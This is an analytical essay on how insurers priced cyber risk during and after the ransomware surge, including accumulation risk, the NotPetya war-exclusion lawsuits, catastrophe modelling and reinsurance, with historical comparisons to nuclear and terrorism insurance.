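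Insurers therefore also reduced the most they could lose on a policy. Companies that had offered limits of $25 million cut them to $10 million, and many limits of $10 million fell to $5 million. When a ransomware attack used up the whole limit, as often happened, halving the limit halved the insurer's loss. Some insurers added a sublimit, a lower maximum for ransomware alone, or made the customer pay a share of each loss. Gow said in 2021 that these two measures were not lasting. Steve Robinson of the broker Risk Placement Services later told PropertyCasualty360 that the market had seen lower sublimits and, in some cases, shared losses, so some insurers seem to have kept them.

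Underwriters also began to ask questions again. Sompo asked what technology customers used for backups and whether they had secured the ports that let staff log in remotely. Some insurers would sell only to companies that had both multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Landaverde compared these conditions to the sprinklers that property insurers require.

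Insurers relied on judgement to set the new prices, much as they had for the old ones. One insurer told researchers that after its ransomware losses in 2020 it had overhauled its underwriting model, but "from my understanding and not from real data".

### Four causes

Ransomware was a new peril under existing policies, and that alone would have made past claims a poor guide to future losses. More data on breaches would have helped insurers estimate breach losses more precisely, but not ransomware losses. Insurers could expect to correct this kind of error, however, once enough ransomware claims came in.

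That correction became less dependable because attackers changed their methods when insurers and victims changed theirs. According to Gow, attackers searched a victim's financial files to find out how much insurance it had. If they set the ransom to match, a higher limit leads to a larger loss. Data from uninsured companies would not show this form of moral hazard. From the middle of 2020, attackers increasingly stole files as well as encrypting them, so a company that could restore everything from backups still had a reason to pay. A discount given for good backups in 2019 would have been too generous a year later, even if the customer had changed nothing. Attackers also moved from targets with about $200 million in revenue to targets with $1 billion or more.

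Competition explains why insurers were slow to raise prices better than it explains why they set them too low in the first place. By the end of 2019 insurers knew that ransomware was spreading, and Gow said they understood the implications. But an insurer that raised its prices alone would probably have lost customers to rivals, and careful customers might have left first because they could most easily get cover elsewhere. Most insurers waited until losses forced their rivals to raise prices too.

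Poor information about policyholders made it hard to charge each one according to its risk. Gow said that two years earlier Sompo had not been asking detailed questions about the defences that mattered against ransomware. Without the answers, an insurer could have set the right average price and still charged companies with weak security the same as those with strong security, so the weakest would have paid the least relative to their risk.

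All insurers faced the same criminals in 2021, so the new peril cannot explain why AIG's loss ratio was 130.6% and Hartford Fire's was 16.3%. Chance explains part of the gap. Norman Niami, an actuary at an insurers' trade association, said that an insurer might have thousands of cyber claims, but a handful would determine its result. Starr's loss ratio, for example, fell from 96% in 2024 to less than 4% in 2025. But Hartford Fire's stayed below 32% in all five years, which is hard to attribute to luck. It may have chosen its customers better, or sold smaller policies to safer kinds of business, but its loss ratios don't show which.

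On this evidence, the change in peril and the attackers' adaptation made prices too low, competition kept them too low for at least a year longer than necessary, and poor information left some insurers far more exposed than others.

### Did annual repricing save the method?

The episode arguably vindicates the early insurers. They guessed at prices, and when the guesses proved too low, they replaced them within about two years. By 2022 the median loss ratio had fallen to 51%. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the market's average for 2022 to 2024 between 40% and 50%.

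Whether prices were too low also depends on the profits of the good years. Multiplying each year's premiums by its loss ratio puts AIG's claims from 2018 to 2022 at roughly 73% of its premiums, and Chubb's at about 52%. AIG had the worst single year of any insurer in the list, but over the five years it still paid less in claims than it collected in premiums, though more than the 65% that a typical price allows for claims.

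This is a good argument for one-year policies and small first limits, but a weaker one for guesswork, because the recovery depended on conditions that may not hold for another new risk. A company usually knows at once that ransomware has locked its computers, so insurers learned about these losses quickly. They also started with a large margin, whether by judgement or luck, and shared the losses with reinsurers. Swiss Re estimated that by 2020 about half of all cyber premiums ultimately went to reinsurers.

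Events outside insurance helped too. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Robinson believes that many criminal groups turned their attention from American targets to the war. Woods and Wolff thought it too early to say whether results improved in 2022 because of better underwriting or because of shocks like the war. If those groups had kept attacking at their earlier pace, the new prices might also have been too low.

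Customers bore much of the burden when insurers corrected their prices. In 2021 many got half the cover for a higher premium, when they were most likely to need it. An insurer that can reprice every year is fairly safe from a bad guess, but its customers can't count on the same protection next year.

Annual repricing also works less well when claims are slow to settle. In June 2026, the rating agency AM Best reported that third-party cyber claims, those brought by people other than the policyholder, were trending up by 30% and usually take longer to resolve (Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium, More Third-Party Claims*, 2026). If a lawsuit takes three years, the insurer will have renewed the policy at least twice before it knows what the first year cost.

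### Prices fall again

The hard market, with its rising prices and strict terms, did not last long. Global cyber rates have fallen every quarter since the third quarter of 2023, including a 4% drop in the third quarter of 2026, according to the broker Marsh (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). American rates were flat that quarter after a run of cuts. Coverage limits have also grown back. PropertyCasualty360 describes insurers that once offered $1 million or $2 million and now offer $5 million, and $10 million is again normal for large accounts.

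Claims have risen while prices have fallen. NAIC's newest report puts the American loss ratio at 53% for 2025, up from 48.7% in 2024 and the highest since the ransomware surge. Insurers reported 56,323 claims, 20% more than a year earlier. NAIC calls the present market "the inverse of the 2021 hard market", according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). Loss ratios still vary widely among the largest groups, from 88% at Berkshire Hathaway to less than 4% at Starr.

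American insurers' cyber premiums rose by 5.3% in 2025, to $7.46 billion. AM Best attributes most of this growth to insurers moving business from offshore companies to American ones, according to Mixides (2026), in *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*, so it is not evidence of higher prices. The average premium fell by about a fifth because the number of policies rose by 33%, to 5.84 million. Most of that increase came from endorsements, so the fall in the average is a poor measure of how prices changed.

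Primary policies, which pay first when a customer has a cyber loss, are a better guide. NAIC's figures imply that their average premium fell by about 9%, from roughly $2,530 to $2,300. If claims had not changed, that fall would have raised the loss ratio on these policies from about 49% to 54%. The ratio actually rose to about 57%, so lower premiums probably explain more than half of the increase and costlier claims the rest.

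Among Chubb's customers with revenue of $1 billion or more, cyber claims fell from about 15 to 10 per 100 policies, while the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected loss per policy therefore rose by a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. An underwriter who counted only claims would have thought the risk was falling. Among Chubb's small and medium-sized customers, the average claim fell by about a third, to $142,000.

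Christopher Graham of AM Best told reporters that the earlier ransomware surge had led to an "immediate increase in pricing", whereas now losses are rising while prices fall. But by Gow's account, insurers watched ransomware spread for about a year before they did much, so the present delay looks more like 2019 than Graham's contrast suggests.

Analysts disagree about how this will end. AM Best keeps a stable outlook for cyber insurance and credits insurers with continued caution. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* includes a scenario in which sustained underpricing leads to a correction like that of 2021 and several years of underwriting losses. Insurers know more about their customers than they did in 2018, and those customers have better defences, but insurers have less room for error. In 2018, claims could have risen to 2.9 times their level before they used up the median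 insurer's premiums. At the market's 2025 loss ratio, a rise to 1.9 times would be enough, and an insurer with expenses of 25% of premiums would lose money if claims rose above 1.4 times their level.

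## Why were cyber events that hit many firms at once so hard to price?

Ransomware gangs mostly attacked companies one at a time, so insurers could learn from early claims and raise their prices. A flaw in software that thousands of companies use could harm all of them in the same week, before insurers can change their prices. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once.

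Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $3.1 million. It would pay more than $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand.

If half of that risk instead comes from one event that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and costs every policyholder $1 million, the expected loss is still about $10 million. But the insurer pays about $5 million in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 200, and the standard deviation rises to about $70 million.

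An insurer that planned to spend 65% of its premiums on claims would charge $15.4 million in total for these policies. In an ordinary year its loss ratio would be about 33%, close to the 35% median for American cyber insurance in 2018. It would also have a 90% chance of going 20 years without the event. Cyber insurers therefore couldn't use their good years to rule out a risk like this, though the similar loss ratios don't prove that they faced one.

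### Why more policies don't help

Insurers normally make their results steadier by selling more policies. If the loss on each policy has variance σ², and the losses on any two policies have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss over N policies is

σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ², so the total never falls below that floor. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the floor for a single shared event:

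q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here q is the chance of the shared event (0.005 in the example), S is the average loss per policy when it happens ($1 million), and I is the average loss per policy when it doesn't ($5,000). The square root of the result, about $70,000, is the lowest standard deviation per policy the insurer can reach.

| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, all losses independent | Standard deviation of the average loss, half the risk from a shared event |
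|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $70,533 |
| 1,000 | $3,146 | $70,216 |
| 100,000 | $315 | $70,181 |

With 100,000 policies, the shared event would cost $100 billion.

Selling more policies doesn't help the insurer estimate the risk either. A thousand policies in force for a year provide 1,000 policy-years of evidence about independent losses, but only one year of evidence about the shared event. By the 3/n rule, the insurer would need 600 years without the event to bring the upper bound on its frequency down to 0.5% a year.

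A property insurer can limit how many claims it faces at once by not covering too many houses on one coast. Awiszus and colleagues point out that cyber losses have no simple geographical boundary. They distinguish a weakness that many firms share, such as a bug in common software, from contagion, in which one firm's infection spreads to others. The costliest cyberattack of the 2010s involved both. An insurer can model a shared weakness by including a risk factor common to its policyholders, but to model contagion it has to know how those policyholders are connected.

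### NotPetya

In 2017, attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program that businesses used to send tax and invoice data to Ukraine's government. They hid a backdoor in the program's updates. The drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that downloaded these updates automatically. On 27 June the attackers used the backdoor to release NotPetya, malicious software that encrypted files and spread by itself.

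NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). It eventually reached more than 40,000, and Merck said it disrupted manufacturing, research and sales. NotPetya also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil producer Rosneft. The software displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not designed it to let victims recover their files, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

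The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Woods and Wolff report that insurance covered only $3 billion of this, of which companies claimed $300 million under policies that expressly covered cyber losses. Most of the other $2.7 billion came from silent cover, meaning older policies that neither named nor excluded cyber losses. An insurer that priced a factory's policy from fire and flood claims had charged nothing for the possibility that all its computers would fail together.

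The best-known policies, those held by Merck and Mondelez, partly addressed cyber damage. Merck's 26 "all risks" property policies covered up to $1.75 billion in total above a $150 million deductible, and counted the corruption of data or software as physical damage. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, had a property policy from Zurich that covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", according to conference slides by Masters (2022). These insurers had agreed to pay for damaged data, but they probably had not worked out how much one piece of software could cost them across all their customers.

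### Was it war?

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for losses from NotPetya. Most of its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. The American and British governments also blamed Russia, which denied it.

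The trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It found that no court had applied a war exclusion to similar facts. Insurers knew that states carried out cyberattacks, yet they had left the wording almost unchanged for years, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. The court did not need to decide who had launched the attack.

On appeal, an insurers' trade association argued that the exclusion applied to any unfriendly act by a state. A group of international lawyers replied that "war" and "hostilities" had long meant armed force between states. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2023), the Appellate Division upheld the ruling in May 2023 because it found that the exclusion required military action. By then eight insurers were still contesting $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's cover. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to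 hear their appeal, but they settled in January 2024, just before the argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

Mondelez said it had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, and it claimed $100 million. Zurich agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim in June 2018 under its war exclusion, and withdrew the denial seven weeks later. The dispute still went to court in Illinois. The companies settled in late 2022 on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on whether the exclusion applied.

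The expected cost to insurers of an attack like NotPetya depended on whether the war exclusion applied. An underwriter who trusted the exclusion would have estimated that cost at zero, but without it Merck's claim alone came to more than $1 billion. Insurers waited more than four years for the first ruling on whether the exclusion applied.

### Rewriting the policies

Insurers and regulators had known about silent cover since at least 2012. In July 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, told them to measure and manage the cyber risk in all their policies, including those that didn't mention it. Lloyd's went further by requiring its insurers to state plainly whether a policy covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020. The change took time to spread. Woods and Wolff cite a 2020 study by Wrede and colleagues, who examined 48 traditional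 policies and still found considerable silent cover in the German market.

Clear wording lets an insurer charge for a risk or refuse it, but it doesn't reduce accumulation. A company that loses cyber cover under its property policy may instead buy a cyber policy from an insurer whose other cyber customers may all use the same software.

Lloyd's also rewrote the war exclusion. In August 2022 it told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, starting with cyber policies sold or renewed from the end of March 2023. Insurers and brokers drafted four versions of the exclusion. Craig Dunn of the broker Aon told The Record that one of them would exclude even an attack on a single company, such as North Korea's hack of Sony in 2014, but that most insurers had chosen narrower wording.

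Another version excludes losses in an "impacted state", a country at war or one whose critical infrastructure has been severely damaged. If Russia attacked a company with offices in Ukraine and the United States, the insurer would exclude the losses in Ukraine and pay for those in the United States. If this wording had applied in 2017 and Ukraine had counted as an impacted state, insurers would not have had to pay for Merck's losses there, but they would still have owed the company for losses at its much larger operations elsewhere. They would also have had to prove that a state was responsible, which the courts in Merck's case never had to decide.

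### How a cyber catastrophe model works

Modellers of hurricane losses can draw on a long record of storms. Cyber insurers have nothing comparable, so they start from an invented disaster. Georgiou (2024), in *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling*, sets out a model that the insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re built together. It works in five steps:

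1. The modellers write a scenario. In one, attackers hide destructive code in an update to widely used software. In another, malware spreads by itself, as NotPetya did. The third is an attack on industries that rely on computer-controlled machinery.
2. They estimate how many companies share the vulnerable technology and how far the attack gets. It has to enter a company's system, gain wider control, spread through the network and then do damage. At each stage, the modellers multiply the share of companies exposed by the share where the attack succeeds.
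3. They adjust the number of affected firms. Each company belongs to one of seven risk categories, depending on its size and industry, and regions that the attack reaches later have 25% fewer victims.
4. They choose a range of outage lengths, so that a few victims are out of action for much longer than the average. A victim's lost profit is its daily revenue, times the share of revenue it loses, times its gross margin, times the days of disruption. They then add the cost of investigation and repair.
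5. They subtract each policy's deductible, apply its limit and add up what insurers would pay. They include smaller losses at firms where the attack failed partway, and at firms that depend on a victim.

For example, if an attack halves sales for ten days at a company with daily revenue of $1 million and a gross margin of 40%, the company loses $2 million in profit. With $500,000 in repair costs and a $250,000 deductible, the insurer pays $2.25 million. If the attack succeeds at 5% of similar companies, the insurer's average loss is $112,500 per policy.

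Errors in the second step compound because each of its four stages applies only to the companies affected at the stage before. If half are affected at each stage, about 6% of all companies suffer the full loss, and raising that share to 60% increases the figure to about 13%. The modellers relied on expert judgement for most of the shares they used and needed many rounds of discussion to agree on outage times.

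Georgiou applies the scenarios to a world market with $14 billion in annual premiums:

| Scenario | Insured loss as a share of annual premiums | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software update | 200% | $28.0 billion |
| Self-spreading malware | 247% | $34.6 billion |
| Attack on selected industries | 92% | $12.9 billion |

Even the worst of these would lead to payouts of only about 3% of the $1.09 trillion maximum that the world's cyber policies could pay. It is much milder than the shared event in the 1,000-policy example, which hits every policyholder. The three companies wanted to reassure investors that the market could survive a disaster, so they had a reason to prefer a loss estimate it could bear, although they describe their inputs as deliberately extreme. Their results also assume that courts will uphold the exclusions for war and for failures of public utilities.

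### How likely, and how large?

European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a year of losses so large that it should occur only once in 200 years. To apply this test, an insurer needs to know how likely a loss is as well as how large. Georgiou declines to give a probability for any of the scenarios, because no current data could support it. An insurer can still use the scenarios to check that it would survive, but not to set a price. The $34.6 billion event would add $173 million a year to the market's expected losses, or 1.2% of premiums, if it came once in 200 years, but $1.7 billion, or 12%, if it came once in 20 years.

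Estimates of the loss itself also vary. *Fending Off the Lions* (Westby, 2021) summarises scenarios that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter published in 2019 for the American market alone. They range from $11.5 billion for a large ransomware attack to $23.8 billion for widespread data loss through a leading operating system. The largest is more than eight times the cyber premiums that American insurers collected in 2020, while Georgiou's worst case is two and a half times premiums. Much of that difference probably comes from the steep price rises of 2021 and 2022, because the same loss is a smaller multiple of higher premiums.

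The closest thing to a test of the first scenario came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. As in the scenario, one update to trusted software failed at many companies at once, but this failure was an accident. The modelling company CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or about 1% to 5% of the $28 billion in the scenario.

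Several circumstances kept the cost down. The update didn't destroy any data, and staff could restore a computer by deleting one file. It went out during Asia's working day, and a fix was ready before American offices opened. Beazley's cyber policies typically cover lost income only if an outage lasts longer than 10 to 12 hours, so insurers owed nothing for lost income from many shorter outages. The episode is good evidence that a brief, repairable outage costs insurers little, but much weaker evidence of what they would owe if an update wiped every machine it reached.

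### A few doubtful losses

Even with more data, extreme losses would be hard to price if the largest recorded losses were unreliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber incidents, of which 3,792 had both a loss figure and full details of the company. Its losses of $1 billion or more were often rounded, and some included awards that nobody was likely to pay in full.

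The researchers estimated how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, then repeated the estimate without some of the largest losses, which were doubtful. For each estimate, they calculated the most that a cautious company with $1 billion in wealth would pay for insurance that covers each loss up to 10% of that wealth. Leaving out the doubtful losses reduced this premium by up to 86% in finance, 93% in administrative services and 99.6%, or a factor of 250, in public administration.

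These are the largest reductions in the range that Peters and colleagues tested, and the premiums are what a buyer would accept, which may differ from what an insurer would charge. Still, an actuary has to decide whether to keep a doubtful billion-dollar loss in the data, and either choice can be a serious mistake, because the record may be an error or the only evidence of what a disaster costs. In most industries, the standard estimates by Peters and colleagues imply that losses have no finite average. An insurer can then calculate an expected loss only because the policy limit caps the payments.

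Losses this extreme can also weaken the case for pooling. Peters and colleagues combined five industries in one portfolio and compared its loss in a very bad year with the average of the five industries' own bad-year losses. Pooling normally makes the portfolio's loss lower than that average, but here it was 27% to 42% higher. The standard errors are around 20 percentage points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

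### Sharing the disaster

To be sure it could pay $1 billion, the insurer in the 1,000-policy example would need about $985 million beyond its premiums. If investors want a 5% annual return to put that money at risk, the insurer must pay them about $49 million a year, almost five times its expected claims. A reinsurer that also covers hurricanes and earthquakes can charge less for the cyber risk because it can hold the same money against all three, which are unlikely to strike in the same year.

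The difficulty of pricing cyber events that hit many firms at once helps explain why insurers passed so much of the business to reinsurers. Woods and Wolff put the share of cyber premiums that went to reinsurers at 46% in January 2021, up from 40% in 2020. According to Georgiou, insurers that bought the most common type of reinsurance contract passed on an average of 50% in 2022. Georgiou expected that average to fall to about 45% in 2024.

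That contract is the quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed proportion of both premiums and claims. Quota shares made up 95% of cyber reinsurance in 2017. The main alternative, excess of loss, pays only when an insurer's total claims pass a threshold. With a threshold of $20 million, almost all the reinsurer's expected cost in the example would come from the shared event, so the reinsurer would have to know how often that event happens to set a price. Under a quota share, it also earns part of the profit in ordinary years and can agree to a price without knowing this frequency.

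Quota shares often cap the reinsurer's losses at a multiple of its premiums, such as 400%. If the insurer in the example passed on half its business, the reinsurer would receive $7.7 million and pay at most $31 million. The insurer would have to pay the other $969 million itself. In Georgiou's worst scenario the average loss ratio would stay below such a cap, so the cap matters most if a disaster is worse than the modellers expected.

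Reinsurance also concentrated the risk in a few companies. Westby reports that four reinsurers received 60% of the cyber premiums that insurers passed on, and an industry insider quoted by Woods and Wolff puts the share of the four largest at close to 80%. As the market grew, these companies did not want to keep adding to their exposure, and many other reinsurers did not want to take any on, so insurers began to look for money elsewhere.

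Some insurers turned to catastrophe bonds. Investors hand over their money at the start and earn a high rate of interest, but if a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. Beazley issued the first bond devoted to cyber risk in January 2023, for $45 million, and AXIS, Chubb and Swiss Re followed by the end of the year. Most of these bonds pay out when the issuer's own losses pass a set level, but Swiss Re's pays out if the American cyber insurance industry as a whole loses more than $9 billion.

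A loss that would ruin an insurer is small for the world's bond investors, but they bought cyber bonds cautiously. Publicly tradable cyber bonds totaled about $415 million at the start of 2024, or 1.2% of the loss in Georgiou's worst scenario. Investors price these bonds with commercial catastrophe models. Insurers issued the bonds because they were short of capital, and Woods and Wolff attribute much of that shortage to a lack of trust in the same kind of models.

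## How well did insurers price other new risks, such as nuclear power and terrorism?

Before cyber insurance existed, insurers had already covered disasters that had never happened. In 1956 American insurers agreed to insure nuclear power stations before the country's first commercial station opened. Fire insurers had faced a similar problem in the 1890s, when businesses began to wire their buildings for electricity. Other insurers covered terrorism and asbestos for decades without setting a separate price for either.

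| Risk | What insurers used instead of claims | What limited their losses | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Inspections and reactor design | Pooled limits and a legal cap on liability | One partly melted core in about 500 reactor-years, then none in more than 4,000 |
| Terrorism | Nothing before 2001, expert judgement afterwards | Ordinary policy limits, then a federal backstop | A $32.5 billion loss in 2001, no payments from the backstop since |
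| Electricity | Laboratory tests of products | Limits on fire policies | Electrical fires remained an ordinary part of fire insurance |
| Asbestos | Claims for other kinds of injury | Yearly limits, but over decades of policies | About $70 billion in costs by 2002 |

A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year.

### Insuring the first reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. Reactor owners soon asked for $50 million or more of liability cover, which no insurer could provide alone. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* describes how insurers responded by forming three pools. Together the pools would pay up to $60 million for damage to a reactor and another $60 million for harm to other people. More than a hundred companies took fixed shares, and foreign reinsurers later supplied about a third of the money.

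Each company had pledged the most it was willing to lose, so to avoid paying twice for one accident, insurers excluded nuclear damage from almost every other policy they sold, including home and plate-glass insurance. Cyber insurers took much longer to use exclusions to deal with silent cover.

An engineer from the pool inspected each plant before the insurers set a price. The insurers took the charge for ordinary fires from existing fire rates, then added a nuclear charge that depended on the reactor's type, use, power and containment. McClure gives the example of a typical power reactor with $53 million of cover. If the rates are per $100 insured, as was usual in fire insurance, insurers charged 4.4 cents for fire, 1.5 cents for miscellaneous risks and 28.9 cents for the nuclear hazard. They had claims data for the fire charge, but the nuclear charge made up 83% of the total. With 30% set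 aside for expenses, the nuclear charge would pay for the loss of the whole reactor about once in 500 reactor-years.

The insurers also kept some control over the risk after selling the policy. If an engineer found a dangerous machine and the owner refused to take it out of service, the insurer could suspend the cover immediately.

After eleven years, claims and expenses together had come to about 55% of the nuclear insurance pools' property premiums. The two worst reactor accidents had cost about $1 million and $2 million. McClure wrote that insurers with thousands of ordinary policies would have cut their prices after such results. The pools did not, because they had few policies and one meltdown could cost many millions.

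The pools also never had to price the worst accidents. Early studies suggested that one might cost $1 billion or more. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government charged a small fee to cover $500 million above the insurers' $60 million, and the law capped the owner's total liability at $560 million. Amendments in 1975 gradually replaced the government's share with contributions from the industry. If an accident uses up the private insurance, every reactor operator must pay part of the remaining claims, up to a maximum. Operators pay only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate its probability to set the contributions. Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

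### One accident in 400 reactor-years?

Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that nuclear insurers judged the danger better than the government did. Trout reports that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while the government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to Trout, a 1992 retrospective study showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

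The insurers never published an estimate of 1 in 400. Chernick and colleagues (1981), in a report for the NRC, worked backwards from the premiums:

accident rate = premium × (1 − expense share) × share of losses from large accidents / payout per large accident

For example, one pool charged $1.38 million a year for $375 million of property cover. With 15% for expenses and 75% of losses from large accidents, the result is 0.235% a year, or 1 in 426. Chernick and colleagues did this for four types of cover, before adjusting for investment income and other features of the policies:

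| Cover in 1981 | Event | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, at the average premium | Claims of $25 million or more from other people | 1 in 277 to 1 in 353 |
| Property, insurers' pool | A loss that uses up the $300 million limit | 1 in 327 to 1 in 571 |
| Property, electricity companies' own pool | A loss that uses up the $375 million limit | 1 in 426 |
| Replacement power | An outage that uses up the $156 million limit | 1 in 187 |

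None of these events is the same as a core meltdown. A reactor can be out of service for two years with little damage, and a core can melt inside an intact building with little harm outside. Comparing 1 in 400 with 1 in 20,000 therefore mixes different kinds of accident.

A bigger problem is that Chernick and colleagues used premiums from 1981, after the insurers had seen the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost its cooling and part of its core melted in March 1979. By 1981 the United States had accumulated 517 reactor-years with ordinary water-cooled reactors, or 416 without the smallest ones. An underwriter could have reached a figure close to 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by 416.

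*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) offers a fairer test by using 1973 premiums and comparing accidents that cause the same amount of damage. Claims from people near Three Mile Island were settled for $25 million. In 1973 insurers charged $1,625 for each $1 million of cover between $20 million and $40 million. If 58% of the premium was available for claims, insurers would break even with one accident of that size in about 1,060 reactor-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* implied one in 33,000 reactor-years, but the Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500.

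By this measure, the insurers' accident rate was too low by a factor of two and the official study's by a factor of 66. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was 38% at the insurers' rate and 1.5% at the official rate. The nuclear charge in McClure's example also supports the insurers' estimate, since it would pay for one destroyed reactor in about 500 reactor-years.

One accident in 500 reactor-years is good evidence against the official figure but weak evidence for any particular alternative, because it is statistically compatible with any true rate from about one in 90 reactor-years to one in 20,000. The size of the insurers' error also depends on how one counts the damage. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* puts their eventual liability payments at about $71 million, including legal costs. For cover at that level, the 1973 premiums implied one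 accident in about 1,700 reactor-years, which makes the insurers too optimistic by a factor of more than three.

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) presents a retrospective analysis by NRC staff of accidents and near misses from 1969 to 1990. The staff found that the danger had fallen since the 1970s, but warned that its absolute level was very uncertain. Their report therefore supports a claim about the trend but doesn't settle Trout's claim, which is about the level.

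Earlier work on near misses did estimate the level of risk, but experts disputed the result. A notice from the NRC (1982) reports an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. Three Mile Island was one of the three events that contributed most to the estimate, so it is not independent of the accident. The nuclear industry's safety institute called it thirty times too high, according to a letter in the files of the NRC (1983). Dividing by thirty gives between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 7,000, much closer to the official figure. But the institute took into account safety improvements made after the accident, so its estimate describes later reactors better than those of the 1970s.

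American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another melted core. A rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years would predict at least ten. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,300 for this later period. Operators had improved their equipment and training, so a figure that was reasonable in 1979 became too pessimistic. The insurers' estimate was closer than the government's for the early reactors, but there is little basis for claiming that they had found the long-run rate.

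### The charge for not knowing

Wood points out that the accident rate implied by a premium is only the rate at which the insurer would break even. If insurers add a margin for uncertainty, they think the accident is rarer than their premium implies. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth, Jacqueline Meszaros and colleagues measured such margins by asking insurance professionals to price risks with the same best estimate but different amounts of uncertainty.

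In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked members of the Casualty Actuarial Society to price cover against a defective product, and 463 replied. In one version the chance of a loss was known to be 1 in 1,000, and in another the actuaries were told it was very uncertain. The median premium for the uncertain risk was about five times higher when losses were independent, and about ten times higher when one defect would affect every product.

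Underwriters added much less. Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues (1995), in *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes*, asked them to price earthquake cover with a loss of $1 million or $10 million and an annual probability of 0.5% or 1%. When experts disagreed about the probability, underwriters charged 19% to 38% more than when they agreed. They charged 15% to 29% more when only the size of the loss was uncertain, and 43% to 77% more when both were.

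These prices were answers to questionnaires, so respondents couldn't lose customers by quoting too much. Underwriters deal with customers and competitors more than actuaries do, which may be why they added less for uncertainty. Even so, both groups charged for uncertainty in addition to the expected loss.

Trout (2024) suggests in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers do this to avoid the winner's curse. When several insurers quote for the same risk, the customer usually takes the lowest price, which tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. An insurer whose estimates are right on average will still lose money on the business it wins unless it adds a margin to them. The nuclear pools needed this margin less because their members charged a common price.

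These surveys change how one should read Wood's result. If the nuclear underwriters added a margin of 19% to 38%, they believed the accident would happen once in 1,260 to 1,460 reactor-years. If they added as much as the actuaries did, they believed it would happen once in 5,300 reactor-years. Their price may therefore have been more accurate than their estimate, because the margin made up for part of the error.

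### Terrorism before and after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout finds that American insurers hardly reacted. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage.

Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. After the attacks, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. The price per dollar of cover rose 276-fold. Ignoring expenses, the old premium would have paid for one total loss every 6,000 years, and the new one for one every 22 years. Underwriters are unlikely to have expected attackers to destroy that much at O'Hare every 22 years. Much of the increase was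 probably a charge for uncertainty and for capital, which insurers were short of after paying their claims.

Lenders often would not finance a large building without terrorism cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the collapse of this cover froze construction and grounded aviation. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer the cover and promised that the government would pay most of a very large loss.

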